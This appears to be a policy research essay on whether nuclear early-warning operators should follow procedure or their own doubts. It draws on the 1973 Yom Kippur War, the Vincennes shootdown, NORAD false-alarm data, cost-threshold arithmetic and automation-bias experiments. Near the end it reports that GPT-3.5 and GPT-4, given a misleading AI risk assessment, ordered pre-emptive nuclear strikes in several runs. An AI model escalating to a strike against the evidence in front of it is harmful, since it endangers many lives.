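Israel had weeks of warning before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973. On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the Syrian army was in position to attack and that Egypt would probably join in. Israeli military intelligence believed that the Arab states would not start a war they expected to lose, and dismissed Hussein's warning as vague. In 1972 it had virtually guaranteed the government five to six days' notice of an attack, but Brookings' *Enigma* recounts that the government got a few hours.

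An American review in December 1973 described the intelligence as "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", according to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), so lack of information was not the main problem. American analysts had reached the same wrong conclusion as the Israelis, partly because they assumed that Israel would know if it was in danger. When one agency agrees with another because it trusts the other's judgment, the agreement adds little assurance.

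Israeli intelligence had also been right to dismiss a very similar warning five months earlier. Its best Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, had reported that war would begin in mid-May, but analysts judged the chance very low, and no war came. According to Ginsburg's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, later told the official inquiry that an officer who sees troops massing for the fourth time takes it for a drill. Missile warning crews could easily fall into the same habit, because they see far more false alarms than real launches.

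But the evidence was stronger in October than in May. Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two. If the army had decided in the spring that a certain number of tanks would trigger a call-up of reserves, nobody in October would have needed to win an argument about Arab intentions. This seems to me the best support 1973 offers for writing the steps beforehand, although a trigger set too low would have called up reservists for every exercise.

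Some writers think the inquiry was too hard on the analysts. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* defends their belief as an ordinary working assumption that turned out to be wrong. The defence is fair, but it also strengthens the case for triggers that don't depend on analysts' assumptions.

Leaders also relied on a source that was not in use. The Forward's *In the trenches panic and disillusionment* reports that Defence Minister Moshe Dayan and the army's chief of staff accepted Zeira's estimate because they expected taps on Arab communication lines to warn them. Colonel Menachem Digli told the inquiry that he had asked for the listening devices two or three times a day from Sunday to Thursday, and that Zeira had refused. They were not used until 14 hours before the war. Adam Raz argues that Zeira deliberately let his superiors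 think the devices were on. A rule requiring a status report on every source, like the one American warning sites now follow, would have made that harder.

The parallel with nuclear warning is loose, because Israeli analysts spent weeks judging what two governments intended, whereas a missile crew has minutes to judge whether anyone has launched. The people who dismissed the warnings were senior officers, so holding junior officers to the official estimate would have made matters worse. Lieutenant Colonel Zusia Keniezer, who ran the Jordan desk, believed Hussein, and his superior called him an "alarmist". Dayan told the inquiry that he had never heard an estimate that disputed Zeira's. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a rule that sent Keniezer's dissent up automatically would have removed that excuse.

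### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. About seven minutes later the ship's crew shot the plane down, killing everyone aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give this as an example of algorithm aversion in *What is Human in Judgment*. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner and that the crew rejected the result.

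According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, but its data were accurate. It recorded a civilian transponder code, no military code, and a steady climb.

The first mistake came from a separate device for reading transponders. An operator selected the airliner at take-off but left the device set to read signals from the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced an F-14 fighter. The device did not pick up that signal again. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that a sailor checked the published schedule but did not find the airliner's flight, partly because the control room was dark. One officer jumped up and said "possible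 COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge the warning, but it had no effect on what followed.

As the aircraft came within about 15 miles, an operator began reporting that it was descending, when it was actually climbing past 12,000 feet. The captain's air defence adviser passed the report on without checking the display in front of him. He later explained that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. The captain's large screens could not show live altitude, and he decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The captain of a nearby American ship, the Sides, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

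Navy medical officers suggested that the operator had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". A later analysis, *The Vicennes incident*, explores whether the computers had swapped the track numbers of Flight 655 and another aircraft. If so, someone may have read the correct altitude of the wrong plane. Some of the crew misread the reassuring data and others never looked at it, so on either explanation it is misleading to say that they weighed the machine's advice and rejected it.

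Supporters of procedure can still cite much of this case. The investigators thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral William Crowe, wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the picture just before firing, and suggested showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. But the rules had contributed to the danger, and a crew that made no mistakes might have fired too. Crowe pointed out that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

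| Case | What people disregarded | What was happening | Equivalent in nuclear warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opana, 1941 | A radar warning | An attack | Missed warning |
| Israel, May 1973 | A warning of war | No attack | False alarm correctly dismissed |
| Israel, October 1973 | Many warnings of war | An attack | Missed warning |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Reassuring altitude and transponder data | An airliner climbing | False alarm treated as an attack |

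A warning crew would repeat the Vincennes error if it saw missiles on its display and ignored a working satellite feed that showed none. American officers did check their satellite feed during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Missed warnings and false alarms call for different rules. Operators should not be able to remove a warning, since the attack might be real. But any operator should be able to make superiors look at reassuring data before they raise the alert, so that a false alarm is not confirmed as an attack.

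### Faults nobody foresaw, and rules that demand too much trust

One objection to strict procedure is that nobody can write steps for every fault. During the simulated attack of November 1979, the direct satellite and radar feeds showed nothing. Lin is therefore too pessimistic in thinking that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the attack for a real one, and that only somebody looking outside that data could have recognised the simulation. Lin would be right about a test that also put simulated signals into those feeds.

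A procedural step can catch a fault that nobody foresaw, such as the faulty chip behind the errors of June 1980, which were exposed by comparing displays with direct sensor data. But a general check like this needs a second source, and Petrov had no independent one in time.

A harder objection is that a procedure can require crews to trust a system more than it deserves. Kahn and colleagues attribute over-reliance on military decision aids mainly to human error, but they make an exception for cases where standard procedures require operators to carry out the algorithm's recommendations without critical thinking. Better training won't solve that problem, since well-trained crews are the most likely to follow the procedure. Strategic Air Command's alert rule before June 1980 was such a procedure, and so were Petrov's instructions, if the BBC is right about Soviet protocol.

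A reasonable rule can also become dangerous if the aid's accuracy changes and nobody revises the rule. Accuracy may change when developers retrain the aid or when an enemy fields a new missile. Planners could use recent test results to set how much the rule requires operators to trust the aid, and let that requirement lapse whenever developers change the software.

### What a recorded dissent would settle

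Much of the disagreement disappears if the rules let operators record a dissent and require them to send it up with the warning. Under such rules, Petrov could have reported his alarm as false, as he did, without breaking procedure. Rules in aviation and at nuclear reactors already permit some departures. An aid that reports its own unreliability would fit these rules, as would a false-alarm adviser if procedure requires crews to run it. A deferring aid would fit if operators can only qualify its assessment. Supporters of strict procedure would still object to letting an operator stop the assessment.

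Permission to dissent may not be enough to make people do it. After the 1973 war, an Israeli inquiry recommended that the Mossad and the foreign ministry produce their own analysis, so that somebody could challenge military intelligence. In 1982, Israel's Christian allies in Lebanon massacred Palestinian civilians. Brookings recounts that a second inquiry found the head of military intelligence had avoided assessing the danger of a massacre because he did not want to clash with the Mossad and the defence minister. Warning crews should therefore have to record a judgement on every serious alarm, whether or not they agree with it, so that nobody has to choose to start an argument.

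Superiors would also have to answer the dissent. On the Vincennes, when an officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, the only response was a raised hand. A better rule would require whoever raises the alert to answer the objection by citing data, which should take only seconds if the data exist.

The two sides would still disagree about what the forces should do while an operator's dissent is unresolved. Supporters of strict procedure would take the protective steps the rules require for the warning, while those who favor heeding the operator's doubt would withhold them. Starting bomber engines does little harm because crews can shut them down again. For steps that an enemy might see and respond to, the choice depends on how much worse it would be to miss a real warning than to act on a false one.

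## How the costs of false and missed warnings set the rule

How much worse it would be to miss a real warning than to act on a false one depends on how likely the warning is to be real and how much harm each mistake would do. Supporters of strict procedure and supporters of operator judgement often disagree about both, and simple arithmetic shows which disagreements change the answer.

### Why most warnings are false

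Bayes' rule is the calculation that showed why the same warning means more in a crisis than in a calm month. It multiplies the odds of an attack before the warning by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such a warning appears during an attack than at other times.

When an event is rare, even a very good detector will produce mostly false alarms. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) illustrates this with an invented search for alien radio signals. Ten signals in a million are artificial, and the software classifies each signal correctly 99.9% of the time. It finds nearly all ten, but it also mislabels about 1,000 natural signals as artificial, so only about one in 100 of its detections is real. In odds form, starting odds of one to 100,000 are multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 999, giving final odds of about one to 100. Someone told only that the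 software errs once in 1,000 cases might wrongly think each detection was 99.9% certain.

Nuclear attacks are rarer still, and most missile launches have nothing to do with them. According to www1.ru (2025), Russia's defence ministry said its Space Forces had detected more than 1,300 launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in 2025. None was a nuclear attack. A decision aid that recognised every launch would have reported all of them, so its accuracy at recognising missiles is little evidence that a warning of attack is true.

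### What the conference counts show

The best public record of how often American warnings were false comes from the conferences that command posts held to discuss them. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 possible threats, 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, and none was an attack. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's thesis, gives NORAD's figures for a longer period.

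| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences over possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The command posts evaluated 999 possible threats in seven years without finding an attack. The chance that any one warning was true could still have been as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level, but it was probably far lower. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of a nuclear attack was one in 1,000 in a year with 200 possible threats, about one warning in 200,000 would have been true.

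These counts also depend on when NORAD chose to hold a conference. Marsh attributes the rise in possible threats to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling conferences. The counts are old, and came partly from now-retired satellites that, Albon notes, also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) notes that NORAD has not released false alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

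An average also hides large differences between warnings. A single faint track and a hundred apparent missiles picked up by both satellites and radar would each count as one possible threat, but the second is much more likely to be real. An operator needs to know how likely the kind of warning on the screen is to be real, and nobody has published figures that detailed.

### What a second sensor adds

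Marsh calculated how often two false alarms would overlap by chance. Six threat assessment conferences in six years gave a rate of one serious false alarm a year (the table covers seven years, so the true rate was slightly lower). For an apparent attack by intercontinental missiles, the second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first to leave at least three minutes of overlap in which to launch. If the alarms are independent, this would happen about once in 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, the window is nine minutes, and an overlap would happen about once in 58,400 years.

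The result is very sensitive to the rate of false alarms. Ten a year instead of one would mean ten times as many first alarms, each ten times as likely to be followed closely by a second. The wait would fall from 19,467 years to about 195.

Whether errors are independent matters even more. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 account for two of the six conferences. Both came from NORAD's computers and communications equipment, so a calculation about independent sensor errors does not cover them. The table below uses invented numbers to show the effect of a shared computer. Each of two displays shows a false attack in one hour out of 1,000, and some of those errors come from a computer that feeds both.

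| Share of each display's errors caused by the shared computer | Both displays false in the same hour | Reduction compared with one display |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000-fold |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 91-fold |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | About 10-fold |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | None |

If the shared computer causes a tenth of the errors, the second display can reduce false warnings by a factor of only about ten, however good its own sensor is. Adding a third display behind the same computer would barely reduce them further.

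Agreement between two displays is much weaker evidence of an attack if they share a source of error. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given hour is one in a million, and both displays would certainly show a real one. A warning on one display raises the chance to about one in 1,000. If the displays are independent, a warning on both raises it to about one in two. If a shared computer causes a tenth of their errors, a warning on both raises it to only about one in 100. An officer who did not know how the displays were wired could not tell which case applied.

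GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that false events continued after the repairs that followed the 1980 alarms. It also listed as a problem that computers at NORAD and other commands processed data differently. Such differences make it harder for officers to compare their screens, but they also make a single software error less likely to appear on all of them.

Waiting for a second sensor shortens the time the president has to decide. Marsh estimated that the second detection would come between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. For an intercontinental missile, the later time would leave the president about 17 minutes instead of 20. For a submarine-launched missile with a 12-minute flight, it would leave at most two and a half minutes and possibly none.

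### When permission to dismiss a warning pays

Suppose an operator may pass every warning up or dismiss those that seem false. In the second case, the operator dismisses a share dF of false warnings and dT of true ones. Let p be the chance that a warning is true. Passing on a false warning costs CF, and dismissing a true one costs CM.

Permission to dismiss saves the cost of the false warnings that the operator stops, which averages (1 − p) × dF × CF per warning. It adds the cost of the true warnings that the operator stops by mistake, which averages p × dT × CM. Permission pays if the saving is larger, and rearranging gives

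dF/dT > [p/(1 − p)] × [CM/CF]

The left side measures how well the operator tells false warnings from true ones. Someone who dismissed warnings by tossing a coin would have a ratio of 1. The right side is the threshold that ratio must exceed. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is about 0.01 when p is 0.01 and 9 when p is 0.9. The cost ratios in this table are invented.

| Chance that the warning is true (p) | CM is a tenth of CF | Equal costs | CM is 10 times CF | CM is 100 times CF |
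|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 90 | 900 |

In an invented example, ten of 1,000 warnings are true, and an operator dismisses 60% of the false ones and 2% of the true ones. The operator's ratio is therefore 30 (60% divided by 2%). On average, letting the operator break procedure stops 594 false warnings and 0.2 true ones. This does more good than harm unless dismissing a true warning is more than about 3,000 times as harmful as passing on a false one. A supporter of strict procedure could reasonably believe that it is that much worse.

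The formula gives an odd result when p is very low. If one warning in 200,000 is true, even an operator who decides by tossing a coin should be allowed to dismiss warnings unless CM is about 200,000 times CF. The same reasoning implies that the country could save money by ignoring its warning system. But p is not fixed, because an enemy who learned that operators dismissed warnings freely might be more willing to attack. It is also an average that includes many weak warnings, so it should not determine what operators may do with a strong one.

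### What changes the costs

CM is easy to overstate. If a warning is true, the missiles are already in flight whether or not the operator dismisses it, so CM includes only the additional harm from losing the warning, such as bombers destroyed on the ground and leaders killed before they could give orders. It is therefore lower for a country whose forces would survive. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which planners expected only about 15% of their mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A Soviet operator who wrongly dismissed a warning would have done terrible harm, but would probably not have disarmed the country.

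CF depends on what happens after the operator passes a false warning on. In June 1980, bomber crews responded by starting their engines, and a command aircraft took off. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war, because senior civilian and military leaders controlled many further steps. Such later checks lower CF, which raises the threshold and strengthens the case for procedure. By 1983, according to Marsh, NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm a launch. This may be why none of that year's 255 possible threats led to a threat assessment conference.

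Later checks need time to work. Crews have only three or four minutes to decide whether a warning is genuine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016). Barrett and colleagues modelled what would happen if the United States and Russia kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, giving both sides longer to resolve false alarms. Their median estimate of the annual chance of a nuclear war started by a false alarm fell from 0.9% to 0.3%.

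Launch on warning makes both false and missed warnings more harmful. A false warning could lead to a nuclear launch within minutes, and dismissing a true one could mean losing forces that the country had planned to launch before impact. Whether this favours letting the operator break procedure or requiring them to follow it depends on which harm increases more.

An attack is more likely in a crisis, so p is higher, which favours procedure. But a crisis may also weaken the later checks. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and reported high confidence if any two of them indicated an attack. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to danger, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough for a high-confidence report. NORAD might also count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

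Counting intelligence as a vote in this way is a poor substitute for Bayes' rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the odds of an attack based on intelligence are 1 to 100, and that a sensor warning is 50 times as likely during an attack as when there is none. The warning raises the odds to 1 to 2, so it is twice as likely to be false as true, yet the system would report high confidence in it.

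The next table combines the two costs with p. All its inputs are invented. The cost of needlessly raising the alert is 1, and the cost of a nuclear war started by mistake is 1,000,000. CF is the first cost plus the second multiplied by the chance that a false warning leads to a launch. That chance is one in ten million if leaders wait for impact. Under launch on warning, it is one in 100,000 if the checks work and one in 100 if they are weak.

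| Situation | p | CF | CM | Threshold for dF/dT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, leaders wait for impact | 0.001 | 1.1 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Calm, launch on warning, later checks work | 0.001 | 11 | 100,000 | 9 |
| Crisis, launch on warning, later checks work | 0.1 | 11 | 100,000 | 1,010 |
| Crisis, launch on warning, weak later checks | 0.1 | 10,001 | 100,000 | 1.1 |

An operator with a ratio of 30 should be allowed to break procedure in every situation except the third. The last two rows describe the same crisis and operator, and differ only in how well officers higher up would catch a false warning. The operator should therefore be able to stop the warning if we think those checks would fail in a crisis, and should follow procedure otherwise.

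Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, concluded from NORAD's figures that under launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference over a possible threat as a false alarm. The criticism is fair for calm periods, when officers resolved nearly all these warnings quickly, but weaker for a crisis if Blair is right that NORAD would then demand less evidence.

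The operator and the leaders may also weigh the costs differently. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model an analyst who must decide whether to alert a leader now or wait for more evidence. They assume that the two agree on how bad each mistake would be. But an operator who fears starting a war could set CF much higher than the leaders would, so the leaders should decide the relative costs in advance and write them into the rule. The model also treats an alert that comes too late for the planned response as a missed one, so an operator who delays a true warning for too long incurs CM even without dismissing it.

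### How a doubt flag changes the answer

An aid's doubt flag is evidence, so it changes p through Bayes' rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning has a 10% chance of being true, and the aid flags doubt on 60% of false warnings and 10% of true ones. A flag then lowers p to about 2%. If CM is 100 times CF, the flag also lowers the threshold from 11 to about 1.9. An operator with a ratio of 10 would then be allowed to dismiss flagged warnings but not others.

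The absence of a flag is also evidence, like an adviser's failure to make a convincing case. In this example, a warning without a flag has a 20% chance of being true, and the threshold rises to 25. People easily overlook this kind of evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell applied their model to Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence had carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misinterpreted.

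The flag may also change how the operator behaves. Suppose an operator who sees a flag dismisses 90% of false warnings (dF) and 80% of true ones (dT). The ratio dF/dT falls from 10 to about 1.1, below the threshold of 1.9, so permission would do more expected harm than good even though the flag is good evidence. Developers therefore need to measure dF and dT separately for flagged warnings.

### When nobody knows how often operators dismiss true warnings

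Warning centres can measure dF from their daily work, but not dT, because they have never received a true warning of a nuclear attack. According to *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, probabilities are "fuzzy" when there is little evidence, and it is unclear how much that should matter to a prudent decision-maker.

The formula still gives an answer in some cases. Since dT cannot exceed 100%, an operator who dismisses 60% of false warnings has a ratio of at least 0.6. The formula therefore justifies permission whenever the threshold is below 0.6, even if the operator would dismiss every true warning. Few planners would accept such a rule, which suggests they think CM or p is higher than the values they enter.

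Exercises can narrow the range. If an operator goes through 30 simulated attacks without dismissing one, the true dT could still be as high as 10%, so with a dF of 60% the ratio is only guaranteed to be at least 6. After 300 simulated attacks without a mistake, the guaranteed minimum is 60. Meeting the threshold of 1,010 in the third situation above would take about 5,000 simulated attacks without a mistake. Crews also usually know or suspect that an exercise is an exercise, so they may forward warnings of simulated attacks that they would doubt if they thought millions of lives depended on the decision.

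Without such tests, planners have to assume a value for dT. If they consider every value from 0 to 100% equally likely, they would use the average, 50%, and the operator's ratio would be 1.2. More cautious planners would use 100%. Barrett and colleagues treated every value as equally likely for a similar unknown, the chance that leaders would launch on a convincing false alarm in a crisis, because they knew of no historical cases. With this and other uncertain inputs, their estimates of the annual chance of a nuclear war started by a false alarm ran from 0.02% to 7%. RAND found in 2016 that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing this risk.

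A planner who can't estimate dT can still have operators send warnings up with a dissent. This rule depends less on dT because superiors can reject mistaken dissents. Suppose they accept 80% of correct dissents and 20% of mistaken ones. An operator's ratio of 30 then becomes 120 for the two levels together. If superiors accepted every dissent without checking, the ratio would stay at 30, and sending up a dissent would have the same effect as dismissing the warning. The planner would also have to estimate the 20% from exercises, but that estimate should be more reliable than one of dT. Superiors would be comparing a stated reason with sensor data, which is easier to simulate than an operator's fear of starting a war.

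## Do people trust machine advice too much or too little?

How well an operator tells false warnings from true ones will depend partly on how much the operator trusts the aid. Automation bias means following machine advice more readily than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion means rejecting it too readily. Either can lead to a false alarm or a missed attack. An operator who trusts the aid too much will pass on its false alarms and dismiss a real attack that it labels as sunlight reflecting off clouds. One who trusts it too little may dismiss a true warning, or keep an alarm going after the aid has correctly traced it to a fault.

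People who want the operator's doubt to prevail tend to fear crews that do whatever the machine recommends, while supporters of strict procedure tend to fear officers who overestimate their own judgment. Features that help with one problem can worsen the other. For example, a button that makes objecting easy helps a crew that defers too much but harms one that already ignores its alerts.

### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

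Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, identified aircraft in pictures as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

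After each answer, an adviser usually offered its own identification, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so it was wrong about half the time. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a nine-country survey that ran the same test in 2022.

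The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could check the picture against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Same error, counting only rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
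| Coded as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

In the headline figures, cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as civilians, and this finding holds up after a check of the denominators. The other headline finding, that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, does not hold up under the same check.

The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and AI advice came in about four-ninths of those, or 524. The 516 rounds in the table must therefore be nearly all the rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The paper's regression, which uses only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, gives fairer figures of 8.3% and 18.2%. The 8.3% means that about one piece of wrong advice in 12 changed a cadet's answer. Even this understates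 how persuasive the advice was, because sometimes it matched a first answer that was already wrong.

The 45% is much less informative, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then heard the AI agree had no reason to switch, and the counts imply that such rounds were recorded as rejections. The AI gave correct advice in only about 258 of the cadets' rounds, yet 229 of those were classed as algorithm aversion. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong almost 90% of the time, but they had got 77% right in practice.

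Most of the supposed rejections must therefore have been agreements. The paper concedes that its measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer. The figures also don't show that the two groups were equally averse, or that aversion is the more common error.

It is also uncertain why the cadets did better when the advice was bad. The civilians may have had more reason to take advice, since they scored 52% in practice on a two-way choice, barely better than guessing. But the gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, so skill alone probably doesn't explain it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making helped. That is plausible, but other differences could also explain the gap. The cadets were volunteers from one American academy, mostly men, and they took the test three years after the civilians,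 when generative AI had become common.

### The earlier nine-country study

The civilians came from a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024), which covered about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice.

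Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index, and estimated how often people at each level would change an answer on an AI's advice. The estimate was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They interpreted this as mild aversion to AI among the least experienced, overconfidence in it among those in the middle, and something closer to balance among the most experienced.

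The curve is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the percentages mix good advice with bad, and changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The top end of the curve also includes few people, since only 25 answered both of the survey's questions about AI knowledge correctly.

Skill at the task had a clearer effect. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time when an AI advised them, compared with 18% for people with perfect scores. The perfect scorers also paid more attention to how well the AI had been tested, following a well-tested one about 20% of the time and a partly tested one about 16%. Most participants had little skill at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would average 2.5.

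The public's error rates are a poor guide to a warning crew's. Horowitz and Kahn defended using the public because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and they saw no reason to expect such people to differ from anyone else. But in the later West Point results, cadets and civilians of the same age differed by a factor of two on the error that matters most here.

### An AI that predicts an attack

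Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment much closer to Petrov's situation. The 113 participants each read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to study 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

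Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data. Tao had written it to suit the experiment. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly calm, but the assessment gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Earlier experience of the AI | Ordered a strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|---|
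| No AI | None | 8.8% |
| Reliable AI | Roughly right four times | 31.4% |
| AI with one failure | One absurdly high assessment in four | 9.1% |

Four correct answers from the AI more than tripled the share of participants who started a nuclear war against the evidence in front of them. The AI had no secret information, and participants knew it had worked from the same 25 indicators. Four answers is a very short record, since a machine that chose between "attack" and "no attack" by tossing a coin would get four in a row right about 6% of the time.

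The groups were small. The percentages fit 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44, and these group sizes add up to the full sample of 113. With 35 people, the true rate in the reliable-AI group could be anywhere from about 19% to 48%. Only 9% of participants had a military affiliation and only 7% had significant knowledge of nuclear security, while 68% reported no significant relevant expertise. All the results also come from a single test crisis.

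Tao also did not include a group that received the same assessment from a human expert. People might have deferred to a general just as readily, in which case the problem is deference to advisers in general, not just machines. The AI also recommended a strike, which a warning aid need not do. And an operator who only has to pass a warning up might accept a bad assessment more readily than someone who has to order a launch.

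Seeing one visible failure seems to have removed the effect entirely, and Tao proposes showing operators such failures in training. The proposal is promising, but the failure in training was the same kind as the one in the test, an alarming assessment of calm data. In terms of the previous section's formula, seeing a failure raised the share of false warnings that people dismissed. Nobody measured its effect on the share of true warnings they dismissed, because the fifth crisis didn't include a case where the AI was right and the indicators were misleading.

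Tao also gave the test to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Neither ordered a strike in the fifth crisis without the AI assessment. With a reliable AI's assessment, GPT-3.5 ordered a strike in nine of the ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Letting one aid see another's answer is still worth avoiding, because an operator who sees the two agree may not know that one had read the other's answer.

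People's trust in an aid may depend as much on their expectations as on its record. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop where analysts, former military advisers and others played through a simulated nuclear crisis. Participants embraced the AI when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it when it did not. One said "the AI gave us confidence", while another complained of not knowing what it was optimising for. The report does not give the number of participants who reacted in these ways, so the pattern is a hypothesis more than a finding.

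If warning crews tend to accept advice that fits their expectations and reject advice that doesn't, they can trust the same aid both too much and too little. An officer who expects an attack would accept the aid's alarm, then dismiss its reassurance a minute later.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best field evidence of misplaced trust comes from the American Patriot air defence system during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar detects, and its missiles shoot down those classified as threats. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that American units fired in 11 engagements, nine of them against Iraqi ballistic missiles. In the other two, they killed three airmen by shooting down a British Tornado, which the system had classified as a radar-seeking missile, and a US Navy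 F/A-18, which it had classified as a ballistic missile.

The general who commissioned the study worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley traces that trust to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operator training never covered this. Crews spent their time on "rote drills", and the organisation's culture favoured reacting quickly, firing early and "trusting the system without question". Hawley is reluctant to blame the crews, who in one sense did what the Army had taught them.

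The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, similarly notes that Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic, which would have suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, nine missiles threatened the areas that Patriot defended, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one. The two aircraft lost amounted to about one in 20,000 sorties, but they were 18% of everything that American Patriot units fired at. Crews who judged the software by its overall accuracy would have greatly overrated the reliability of its instructions to fire.

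They also had little to check it against. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, according to the board, and a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". FlightGlobal reports that a Royal Air Force inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found an undetected failure in the aircraft's identification equipment. The battery was working without outside help because vital parts of its communications gear were still on their way to the Gulf. An Army briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), admitted that officers' skills at tracking other aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles.

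Later studies divide the blame differently. CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, also by Hawley, attributes the failures to a complex mix of human and machine causes. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how senior procurement officials and contractors chose to develop the software, though it accepts that human error played a part. If Ding is right, better-trained operators would have helped less than Hawley hopes.

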